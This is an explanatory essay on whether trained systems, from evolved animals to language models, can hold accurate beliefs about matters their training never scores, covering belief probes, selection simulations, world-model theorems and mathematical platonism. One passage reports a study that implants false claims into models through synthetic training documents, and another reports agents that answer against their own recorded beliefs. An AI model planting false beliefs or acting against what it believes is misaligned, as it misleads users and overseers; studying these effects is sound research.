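# Whether learned systems can hold accurate beliefs about matters their training never rewards

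## What counts as an accurate belief about a matter that training never rewarded?

Natural selection shaped animals' abilities through trial and correction over many generations. Engineers train machine-learning models in a comparable way, by running them on examples, scoring the output and adjusting the models to score better next time. Neither process tests a system on everything. The survival of early humans depended on their judgements about food, weather and one another, but presumably never on whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. People nevertheless believe that there are, and they appear to be right. Philosophers of knowledge have long asked how a system can be right about matters outside its testing. The question has become practical in artificial intelligence, because developers want to ask models questions whose answers nobody could check during training.

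The *training signal* is the score that drives changes to a system during training. An *unrewarded matter* is a question on which the system's answers or beliefs never affected its score or, for an animal, its ancestors' survival. Whether a matter is unrewarded therefore depends on what the score measures.

### What selection, prediction and reinforcement score

Under natural selection, inherited traits become more common when the animals that have them leave more surviving offspring. Reproductive success therefore plays the role that reward plays in training. An animal's beliefs affect its reproduction only through its behaviour, so a false belief that leads to the right behaviour does as well as a true one, and a belief that never changes behaviour makes no difference to reproduction.

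Natural selection can still build a good deal of information into an animal. *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) gives the example of birds, which know without being taught that worms are for eating and twigs are for nests. The entry adds that an empiricist, who holds that all knowledge comes from experience, could accept such cases by counting the experience of ancestors. Inborn knowledge would then be a summary of what those ancestors encountered, and it would be puzzling for any of it to extend beyond their experience.

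Prediction training is the first stage in making a language model. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. During training, the model receives the opening of a real passage, and a program compares its prediction with the token that actually followed. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly so that the same opening would yield a higher *p*, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.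 Because the penalty depends on how well the predictions match the text, the model gets a lower penalty by predicting a falsehood where the text contains one.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a number called a *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that received high rewards. The reward may come from a game's result or an automatic check on a piece of code, but for chat models it often comes from people. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, the model writes several answers to one prompt, users rate them, and training moves the model towards the answers with higher ratings. At some stage, training usually also uses a second model that has learned to predict the ratings. The reward in this case measures the raters' approval, which depends on the truth only as far as they can recognise it.

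### A working account of belief

An account of belief that covers both animals and models cannot require speech or consciousness. A workable account treats a belief as a state that carries information about something, guides many kinds of behaviour and fits with the system's other states. A dog that believes there is food in the cupboard will sniff at the door, wait beside it and ignore the empty bowl, whereas a single reflex would not be enough to count as belief.

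Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, applied much the same idea to language models. They implanted false claims, for example that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, by training a model further on synthetic documents that treated the claim as true. They then set tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Across 24 falsehoods, models trained this way generally acted on the implanted claim unless it was blatantly false. Most of the beliefs also persisted when the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false. But one model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used the law in physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Belief in this sense comes in degrees, and a system can hold a belief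 in one setting but not in another.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead. Their preferred tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that reads the model's internal activity while the model processes a sentence and estimates whether the model takes the sentence to be true. They propose four standards for judging whether what a probe finds is belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

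- **Accuracy.** The readings should be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** The readings should respect logic and survive rephrasing. A model that takes "Paris is in France" to be true should take "Paris is not in France" to be false.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding should work for cities, numbers, plants and any other subject.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces its output. If an experimenter pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should start to give worse advice about going out in the rain.

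None of the four is enough alone. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier probe that had learned from labelled true and false sentences. It classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly, depending on which layer of the model it read. On negated versions its accuracy was 37 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. When its training also included negated sentences about companies, its accuracy was still only 53 to 60 per cent. The probe had evidently found something that correlated with truth in its training sentences but not elsewhere. Coherence does not isolate truth either, because other properties, such as being both true and widely believed, can pass the same checks.

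Later results are more favourable. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards and found strong accuracy and use in large models, and moderate coherence. As for uniformity, they found internal directions for truth that held across domains, provided the probes were trained on diverse data. Uniformity had looked doubtful in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein cited evidence that the direction differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

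Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude free will and string theory from their test sets for that reason. On settled questions, "true" and "accepted by the scientific community" apply to nearly the same sentences, but they may diverge on precisely the questions where nobody had an answer to reward. A probe that works everywhere researchers can check it might be detecting either property. Much therefore depends on uniformity, the standard that justifies extending a probe's results to new subjects.

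Researchers can also infer beliefs from behaviour alone. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers used some of the answers to fit a degree of belief between 0 and 1 for each case, then used it to predict the other answers. The predictions ranked the outputs correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This supports the *interpretationist* view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. However, the results are evidence of consistency, and a consistent belief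 may be false. They also don't cover whether beliefs are stable under argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that most models gave up basic commitments in science, history and mathematics under pressure, and that some recent models resisted better but also failed in the end.

### The case that models believe nothing

Sceptics think the word "belief" does not apply here at all. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" in 2021, meaning that it stitches word forms together by their probabilities without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan wrote in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because, at a fundamental level, it only predicts sequences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that training consists entirely of predicting tokens,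 so any beliefs a model had would be about the statistics of tokens. They add that "bat" receives the same code whether it means an animal or a piece of sporting equipment.

That last argument is weak. The code is the same only on entry, and each later layer revises it in light of the preceding words. The argument from the training objective is more serious, and Levinstein and Herrmann answer it with the case of an investor who cares only about returns. She still has beliefs about firms, because they help her make money. Similarly, telling truth from falsehood may help a model predict text. Humans are partly the product of a process that maximises genetic fitness, and they track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that this must happen. They cite evolutionary models in which a false picture of the payoffs is an advantage, and others in which forming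 beliefs has no net benefit, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical.

The example of the investor is little evidence about unrewarded matters, because her returns depend on her beliefs about firms but not on her beliefs about prime numbers. It helps explain how scoring a learner on something other than accuracy can produce true beliefs when those beliefs raise the score, but that explanation doesn't cover beliefs that have no effect on the score.

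In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies that he meant a claim about what models ultimately are. He is concerned with how we use the word "belief", which normally applies to the behaviour of humans and other animals that go and find things out. He thinks the word fits better as designers add vision, tools and a body, and many systems now have some of these. Someone who withholds the word can still ask whether the states that drive a model's answers about unrewarded matters match the facts. Whether the answers are honest is a separate question from whether they are truthful, because an honest answer reports what the system believes and a truthful one reports what is so.

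### Three grades of "never rewarded"

A question can lie slightly or far outside the training signal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary weather reporter that helps separate these cases. The system reads a report of temperature, rainfall and wind measurements, then answers a question. It receives a reward of 1 for stating a measurement correctly and 0 otherwise.

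Suppose a system's training reports came from a place with a mean temperature of 10 °C, and it now receives one from a hotter country. Its training may not have included a reading of 31 °C. This is an *untested instance*, a new question that falls under a regularity that training rewarded many times. A sum that a calculating system has never seen is another example. Engineers ordinarily hope that a trained model will succeed in such cases, although nothing guarantees it.

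Suppose someone asks whether the sun was shining. No instrument recorded sunshine, so the developers could not score answers about it. But sunshine affects the measurements, and a system with a good grasp of how weather works might infer it from them. An effect like this is an *unscored trace*. Friedl and colleagues give Neptune as a historical parallel. The planet is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle found it by telescope in September 1846, one degree from the calculated position. A trace has to be strong enough to use. Whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even is also a physical fact, but no report or observation gives any hint of it.

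The remaining grade is the *causally idle* fact, which has no effect on anything the signal scores. The standard examples are truths about abstract objects. If numbers exist outside space and time, as many philosophers of mathematics hold, then a causal diagram of the weather reporter's world would have no arrow from the infinity of the primes to any measurement or to the score. Whether this is a fact of that kind is disputed, since other philosophers deny that such objects exist or hold that mathematics is about something else. According to the survival-value objection, selection cannot reliably produce true beliefs about things whose truth makes no difference to survival. That objection applies mainly to causally idle facts and hardly at all to the weather reporter's guess about the sun.

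### Answers already in the training text

These distinctions are harder to draw for a language model. Suppose a model correctly asserts that there are infinitely many primes. Even if the fact itself has no effects, textbooks state and prove it, and training scored the model on predicting sentences from those textbooks. The model may therefore be repeating what they say, which leaves the puzzle of how the people who wrote them came to believe it accurately. The same holds for most questions about morality, philosophy and the mind, on which people have written a great deal. User ratings can pass on human opinion in a similar way.

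Untested instances are the easiest to protect from this, because a researcher can make up a question that nobody has answered before. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones and asking about the next draw. For old and much-discussed questions, researchers can keep the answers out of the training text. Several groups have trained models from scratch only on writing from before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. Researchers could in principle ask such a model a question that people answered only after its cutoff.

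Later material is hard to keep out of the training data, however. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models on 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff counted as knowledge, and a correct answer about a later event counted as a sign of leakage. The models' knowledge generally stopped at their cutoffs, but the paper cautions that this measure cannot rule out leakage. Even a correct answer about an earlier event could come from a modern account in the training data. For the classical Chinese model *Lüshi-1840* (2026), the developers searched their training files for markers of later periods and published the counts.

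Events are also the simpler case. Hardly anything written by 1913 settles who would win an election in 1932, so a model that reliably names the winner has almost certainly seen later text. A model that gets a later theorem right might have seen later text or worked the theorem out itself, and only independent evidence that its training text contains nothing written after 1913 can distinguish the two. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because these models are small and are trained on a small fraction of the text used for current ones.

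Two questions therefore need separate answers. Do trained systems ever hold accurate beliefs about unrewarded matters, once repetition is ruled out? If they do, does what training rewarded explain why those beliefs are accurate, or only why the systems hold them?

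## When does reward force a system to represent the world accurately?

Training may not make a system accurate even on the matters it tests, because beliefs affect the system's score only through its behaviour. Some researchers argue that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, and that the two usually differ. Others have proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must carry accurate information about its environment. Each group's results hold under its own assumptions, and the most important assumption is how many different things the system has to do well.

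### The claim that useful perceptions beat true ones

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* ("veridical" means true to the world), Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) used simulated contests to test an assumption often made by students of perception, that selection made perception accurate because truer perceptions help animals survive. In their simplest game, two agents choose among three territories, each holding between 1 and 100 units of food. An agent with the *truth* strategy perceives the exact amounts. An agent with the *simple* strategy perceives a territory as green if its food exceeds a threshold and as red otherwise, and picks at random among the green ones. The simple agent chooses first, because perceiving less takes less time. Each agent also uses energy for every bit of information it perceives, which is about 20 bits for the truth agent and 3 for the simple agent.

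The simple agent loses very little by this. With *m* possible amounts and a threshold at *b*, its expected food when it chooses first is (*m* + *b* + 1)/2 − *b*³/(2*m*²), which is highest at *b* = *m*/√3. For 100 amounts, the best threshold is about 58 and gives an expected 70 units, compared with about 75 for an agent that saw everything and chose first. In the simulations, simple agents drove truth agents to extinction for most thresholds. Even against a badly placed threshold, truth agents won only when gathering information used up little of their earnings. A more complicated world helped truth agents up to a point. With seven territories and four unrelated resources in each, they could win as long as gathering information used up less than about 11.6 per cent of their expected earnings. That limit fell to about 1 per cent when the resources were perfectly correlated.

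The winning strategy in these games produces coarse but true perceptions, since every green territory holds more food than every red one. Mark and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which a middling amount is best. For example, a little dew may be more useful to a thirsty mouse than a large lake. An agent can then put very small and very large amounts into one category, because they are equally bad, and ignore the order of the amounts. Mark and colleagues call this an *interface* strategy, after the icons on a computer screen, which help the user without resembling anything in the hardware. They report that interface strategies can drive out both exact perception and coarse perception that keeps the order.

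The same group then proved in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) that a single payoff function rarely preserves the structure of the world, such as the ordering of amounts, and that the chance it does so shrinks towards zero as the number of states grows. For example, there are 24 ways to rank four amounts by payoff, and only two of them follow the order of the amounts, ascending or descending. With ten amounts, only two of 3,628,800 rankings do.

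The "fitness beats truth" theorem, which Prakash, Hoffman and others published in 2021, compares two ways of using the same sensory evidence. One agent works out the most probable state of the world and acts on the payoff of that state. The other averages the payoff over all the states that the evidence allows. Suppose a patch has a 40 per cent chance of being in a state worth 5 and a 30 per cent chance of being in each of two states worth nothing, while a second patch is certainly worth 4. The first agent assumes the first patch is in its most probable state, chooses it and earns 2 on average. The second agent chooses the second patch and earns 4. If every possible payoff function counts equally, the probability that the averaging agent does strictly better is at least (|*X*| − 3)/(|*X*| − 1), where |*X*| is the number of different percepts available. This bound is one third for four percepts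 and about 0.98 for a hundred. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* assigns the single-celled *Euglena* two perceptual states because its eyespot only detects light. For two percepts the bound is negative, so it is uninformative because any probability satisfies it.

This result depends largely on the definition of the truth-seeking agent. An agent that kept all the probabilities and averaged over them would make the same choices as the winner while having a fuller and more accurate picture of the world. The theorem is good evidence against acting on a single best guess, but much weaker evidence against having accurate beliefs. It also applies to only one payoff function at a time. Supporters of the interface theory nevertheless use such results to suggest that even space and time may have little basis in reality, and *Fusions of Consciousness* describes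 the idea that seeing the truth makes an animal fitter as "flatly contradicted by the mathematics of evolution itself".

### The reply from several goals

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) base their reply on the fact that animals use the same senses for many purposes. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If selection fitted its perception to egg-laying alone, very fresh and very salty pools would look the same to it. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water, so this perception would make food hard to find.

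A defender of the interface theory could answer that the pools look different to the frog when it is hungry. Berke and colleagues reply that perception does not seem to work this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer after a person has measured both. One well-known experiment had suggested that hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack, but the effect vanished when researchers gave participants another reason for wearing it. Psychologists still disagree about this, and Berke and colleagues present their argument as conditional on perception being fixed in this sense.

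Their simulations followed the earlier ones closely. A resource comes in 11 amounts, and each agent inherits a fixed code that maps each amount to red or green. An agent makes 100 choices in its lifetime. It always knows which goal applies, and it picks the colour with the higher expected payoff for that goal. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their earnings, with occasional mutations. The researchers counted a code as veridical if it split the range at a single point, for example with amounts 1 to 5 red and 6 to 11 green. Only about 1 per cent of possible codes meet this definition.

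A veridical code came to dominate in 8 per cent of simulations with one goal, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. So many goals were needed because they were random and often resembled one another. When the researchers used just two goals and controlled how far their payoff curves overlapped, veridical codes dominated in every run with about 10 per cent overlap and in 91 per cent of runs with about 50 per cent overlap.

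These codes are veridical only in a limited sense, because a creature that sees two colours cannot tell an amount of 1 from an amount of 5. The simulations also assume that neighbouring amounts have similar payoffs, and Berke and colleagues expect no pressure towards veridical codes where payoffs change erratically from one amount to the next. They make another exception for a creature that can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks, since it could devote a dimension to each task and so keep separate interfaces. This exception may matter more for large neural networks than for frogs, because a network can have a great many internal dimensions.

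Other critics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Edelman accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but he expects evolution to favour percepts that accurately reflect the relations between objects. The psychologist Barton Anderson pointed out in 2015 that an animal also has to correct a bad situation. A frog that perceives only "bad water" cannot tell whether to look for saltier or fresher water.

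### A worked example with salt

A small calculation shows where the pressure to represent the world accurately comes from. A creature chooses between two pools, each of which independently contains salt in amount 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. For laying eggs (goal A), these amounts give rewards of 0, 6, 6 and 0 respectively. For feeding (goal B), they give 0, 0, 6 and 6. A creature choosing at random would get an average reward of 3 under either goal.

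Suppose the creature can distinguish only two kinds of pool, and that its senses fit goal A. Amounts 2 and 3 look good to it, and amounts 1 and 4 look bad. Each pool looks good with probability one half, so at least one of the two looks good with probability three quarters, and the creature earns 6 × ¾ = 4.5 on average. No creature could do better on that goal. Under goal B, however, the good-looking and bad-looking pools each include one amount that pays 0 and one that pays 6. Its senses therefore don't help it choose, and it earns 3, the same as it would by choosing at random. Senses that fit goal B would likewise be useless under goal A.

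| What the creature can tell apart | Goal A | Goal B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 from 1 and 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 3 and 4 from 1 and 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 3, 4, and a merged category of 1 and 2 | 4.125 | 4.5 | 4.3125 |
| All four amounts | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

No other two-way code averages more than 3.75 either. Any two amounts give different rewards under at least one of the goals, so a code that merges any two loses some reward, and only a code that separates all four earns 4.5 on both goals. The example also depends on the senses being fixed. A creature that could switch between the first two codes as its goal changed would earn 4.5 on both goals without ever distinguishing more than two kinds of pool at once.

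Goal A alone does not reward telling amounts 1 and 4 apart, so a creature that confuses them loses nothing. Adding goal B rewards the distinction. If some pools are also slightly pink, there are eight kinds of pool. But if the colour affects neither the eggs nor the food, a creature that perceives only the four salt levels still earns 4.5 on both goals. Adding more goals would make no difference unless at least one of them rewarded pink water differently.

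### Which distinctions a set of goals protects

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general version of this result for any creature or program that uses one fixed code for all its tasks. The *task distance* between two states of the world is the squared difference between their payoffs, averaged over tasks, with frequent or important tasks given more weight. If the two salt goals count equally, the distance between amounts 1 and 4 is 18 and the distance between 1 and 3 is 36. Two pools that differ only in colour are at distance 0. Merging states at distance 0 adds no error, but merging any others makes the code's estimates of payoffs worse on average. If every pair of states has a distance above 0, any merger adds an error of at least π²δ, where π is the probability of the rarest state and δ is the smallest distance.

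Dalla Riva calls a code *ecologically veridical* if it keeps every distinction that the tasks require. Adding a task can increase the number of required distinctions but never reduce it. A creature with too few percepts to keep every required distinction does best by keeping those that most affect its success. A bird of prey, for instance, may see movement very finely and the texture of stationary objects poorly. The proofs also show that, in an idealised large population, selection converges on the best code that mutation can reach.

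In this framework, "fitness beats truth" is the special case of a single task. But even a single task can favour a code that separates all four salt amounts if each amount has a different payoff, as it would if the payoffs for goal A were 0, 5, 6 and 1. Mark and colleagues obtained interface strategies partly because their payoff function gave some very different amounts the same value.

A system can earn the same reward whether or not it represents differences that don't affect reward. For example, a creature loses no reward by merging two pools that differ only in colour, and it loses none by telling them apart if it has spare percepts. Something other than the training signal, such as the learner's inductive bias, must determine which it does. The percepts themselves can also be anything, provided that they differ from one another. Selection of this kind favours a code that carries the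 right information, but the code need not resemble what it represents.

### What an agent must know in order to adapt

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a related result about agents that act over time. If an agent can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment, it must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model represents which things influence which others, not just which tend to occur together.

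Friedl and colleagues use the same idea of adaptation in their weather example. Suppose the reporter learns that its wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind", while the developers check its answers against a different station. A reporter that had only learned to repeat the gauge's reading would keep answering "no wind". A *robustly capable* agent, which by definition acts optimally after any such change, stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from its prior expectations and the other measurements. To do this for every possible change, it needs information about how the parts of the system affect one another. The definition is extremely demanding because it requires the best response to all changes, including those that never occurred in training.

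### What an agent must know in order to reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either carry out a repair in a set order or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1.

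By a world model they mean a table that gives, for each state and action, the probability *P* of each next state. They prove that anyone who could see how the agent would act for each goal could work out this table from its choices, and that each estimate would be off by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.03 if it can handle goals of 501 steps. The error is at most 0.1 even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 501 steps. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If the outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error of the agent that handles 51-step goals could be nearly 0.007, almost seven times the probability itself.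 Such an agent might be competent and still be badly wrong about rare events.

The proof relies on either-or goals. For example, a lever might open a door with unknown probability *p*. The agent's first move must commit it to one of two ways of satisfying its goal: the door opens at most *k* times in *n* pulls, or it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent tends to choose the likelier option. As *k* increases from 0, its choice switches near *k* = *np*, so dividing the switching point by *n* gives an estimate of *p*. The agent may choose wrongly where the two options are almost equally likely, which happens within roughly √(*np*(1 − *p*)) of the switching point. Dividing by *n* gives an error in the estimate of roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is why the bound has this form.

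The proof fails for single-step goals, and Richens and colleagues show that this is a real exception. A *myopic* agent, which optimizes only the immediate result of its next action, can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. For example, it would choose the same lever whether the two levers' chances of success were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. This exception does not apply to the prediction training of language models, which scores probabilities directly instead of rewarding choices of action. The expected penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies, so training pushes a next-token predictor towards accurate probabilities at every step, although these are probabilities of text.

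### How much the world-model theorem establishes

The theorem is stronger than several older results. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's proof allows a "model" that responds to every state with the same action. Leonard Savage showed that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs, but these beliefs could be entirely false. The table in the new theorem has to match the actual environment. The new theorem also counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models because the world is its own best model.

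Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the table with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on near-perfect agents, at least in a setting this simple.

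The proof needs only about *n* simple goals for each probability it recovers. An agent that performs well on those goals has enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment, including goals that never came up in training. Competence on a modest range of tasks can therefore guarantee that the answers to many untested questions are available in the agent's behaviour. But Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent plans with the model, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

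The guarantee also has gaps that depend on the kind of test. Suppose two features of the environment always change together, and one causes the other. An agent can reach every goal perfectly without any information about which is the cause, because the same table of probabilities fits both possibilities. Richens and colleagues combine the new theorem with the one from 2024 to infer that an agent does need that information to adapt to changes in the environment.

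The original proof also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part, agents that act partly at random, and agents with a narrower range of goals.

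### Models that keep only what affects reward

The success of MuZero, a program that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, seems to conflict with these theorems. MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games by planning with a model that it had learned itself. Its designers trained the model to predict the reward, the likely final result and the program's own choice of move, but not what the board or screen would look like. The model's internal states could therefore leave out anything that did not help with those three predictions.

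In the same year, Christopher Grimm and colleagues generalised the idea, calling it *value equivalence*. Two models are value-equivalent if they lead to the same calculations of expected reward for a given set of behaviours and a given set of ways to value outcomes. When the sets are small, many inaccurate models are equivalent to the true one. Fewer remain equivalent as the sets grow, until only the true model is left. The approach is appealing in practice because a model with limited capacity should not use it on details that never matter. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

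The apparent conflict with Richens and colleagues comes from a difference in the range of goals. In their framework, any state can be a goal, so every difference between two states affects success on some goal, and an agent competent at all these goals must represent every difference. MuZero had to pursue only one kind of reward in each game. Still, winning at chess depends on almost every detail of where the pieces stand, so a single goal may require a nearly complete picture of the position. It would not require any information about what the pieces are made of.

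Language models are closer to the case with many goals. People write about nearly everything, and any fact that changes what they write can affect the penalty a model receives for predicting it badly. Prediction training therefore rewards a very wide range of distinctions, but only as far as they show up in the text. Researchers test whether real systems pick up these distinctions by looking for a world model inside trained networks.

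### Rewarding outcomes and rewarding beliefs

An agent may have the right information and fail to act on it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in models that work with both images and text. In one task, an agent lifts cups one at a time to find a red cylinder, and it can answer at any time. Before each action, it writes down which answers it still considers possible. The untrained models often wrote that several cups remained and then guessed anyway. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own notes listed several possible answers, they answered between 3 and 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and task.

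The usual training method gives a reward only if the final answer is correct. Suppose the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4. Guessing cup 4 is right half the time, and a correct guess earns the same reward as an answer backed by evidence. Sin and colleagues instead used a simulator that contains the rules of the task, so it can compute the *posterior*, the correct probabilities given what the agent has seen so far. The reward depends on how the agent's next action compares with what a good decision-maker would do with those probabilities. Lifting another cup scores close to 0, while guessing cup 4 scores about −7 whether or not the guess is right.

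The new reward improved accuracy over the untrained models in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 per cent on average. Two standard methods that train on the final answer alone made the models less accurate on average. With the new reward, the share of episodes in which agents gave an answer with sufficient evidence rose from 8 to 51 per cent on the first benchmark, from 0.4 to 12 per cent on the second, and from 36 to 74 per cent on the third. The rate at which agents committed to answers that contradicted their own notes fell to between 0.1 and 2.2 per cent.

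By the standards for belief described earlier, however, training improved the agents' use of their beliefs much more than the beliefs' accuracy. Across all turns, the trained agents' notes were not consistently more exact than the untrained models' notes, and with the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more likely to be correct. The trained agents did better because they waited until they had enough evidence. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, but its main version uses correct beliefs computed by the simulator to score actions and never scores the notes.

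The ordinary reward does favour patience in the long run, since lifting one more cup would turn a 50 per cent chance into near certainty after only a short delay. The agents trained on it did not learn this, probably because the reward for any single episode gives so little information about which steps were sensible. The theorems describe agents that already perform well, and they do not guarantee that a particular training method will produce one.

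Scoring beliefs directly can fail to reward an agent for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a judge who knows where the cylinder is scores the share of an agent's claims that are true. The note "cup 2 or cup 4" gets one half. The note "cup 4" gets 1 or 0, which also averages one half, and in half of all cases the lucky guess gets the higher score. A score based on the posterior separates the two notes, giving −0.07 to the first and −9.92 to the second. Sin and colleagues tested a version that included this score and found that scoring the actions was enough. But both versions need a simulator that can list all the possible answers and identify those consistent with the evidence, and nobody knows how to build one for most of the questions people would like to ask a model.

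## Why should survival have produced true beliefs about abstract matters?

The results so far concern an environment that a system acts in, where being wrong can lower its score. *Platonism* is the view that numbers exist outside space and time and independently of human minds. If it is true, facts about numbers have no effects, so a platonist who accepts that natural selection shaped the human mind has to explain how selection could have made people right about numbers.

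### Wallace's doubt about mathematical ability

In *Darwinism Applied to Man* (1889), Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, accepted that the human body descended from that of an animal but denied that selection could explain mathematical ability. He argued that selection acts through life and death and cannot improve a creature beyond its needs at the time. He could find no struggle in which mathematical ability had decided who survived. The Greeks' resistance to the Persians, for example, did not depend on their few mathematicians.

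Wallace also argued from how much mathematical ability varies between people. A trait that selection maintains should be present in the whole species and stay within about a fifth or a sixth of the average. But he thought that fewer than one person in a hundred had real mathematical ability, and that a first-class mathematician had at least a hundred times as much of it as an ordinary person. He concluded that the ability had some other cause, which he took to be spiritual.

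These figures are guesses, and Wallace had no unit for measuring the ability. He also relied on reports that some peoples counted only to two or three, which he interpreted according to a Victorian ranking of races. His own remarks on music suggest a different reading. Bands that Europeans had trained in other parts of the world played modern music well, and he took this as evidence that musical ability had been latent in people who had never used it. If mathematical ability is also latent, few people will show it where nobody teaches mathematics, however common it is.

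Darwin's disagreement with Wallace was about human beings in general, and it began twenty years earlier. When Wallace was about to publish a review that made an exception for humans, Darwin wrote to him on 27 March 1869 that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child", meaning natural selection. After reading the review, Darwin wrote on 14 April, "I differ grievously from you", and added that he saw no need for an additional cause to explain humans. Wallace replied four days later that he would have found his own opinions equally wild a few years before. Darwin died in 1882, so he never answered the argument about mathematics.

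The usual answer to Wallace is that mathematical ability is a by-product of abilities that were useful for other reasons. That could explain why people can do mathematics, but a platonist also needs to explain why the results are true of numbers.

### The reliability challenge

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf stated this second problem in *Mathematical Truth* (1973). He thought sentences about numbers should have the same kind of meaning as other sentences. "There are two primes between 10 and 15" looks just like "There are two cafés between the station and the bridge", so it seems to be about objects. But an account of mathematics should also allow for people knowing such things. Benacerraf favoured a causal theory of knowledge, on which a person can know about something only through some causal connection with it, and nobody has such a connection with an object outside space and time.

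Few philosophers now accept that theory of knowledge, but Hartry Field showed in 1989 that the problem does not depend on it. If platonism is true, mathematicians' beliefs agree with the facts about numbers to a remarkable extent, and this agreement needs an explanation. The demand for one is called the *reliability challenge*. In *A Platonist Epistemology*, Balaguer quotes Field's comparison with a person who claims to be right about daily events in a remote village in Nepal, though no mechanism could explain how. Field held that if the agreement seems impossible to explain even in principle, this counts against believing in mathematical objects, whatever the other reasons for believing in them.

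When beliefs agree with facts, the usual explanation is that the facts influenced the beliefs, as rain makes people believe it is raining. Sometimes the beliefs influence the facts instead, as when a bank fails because its customers expect it to. Platonism rules out both explanations in mathematics.

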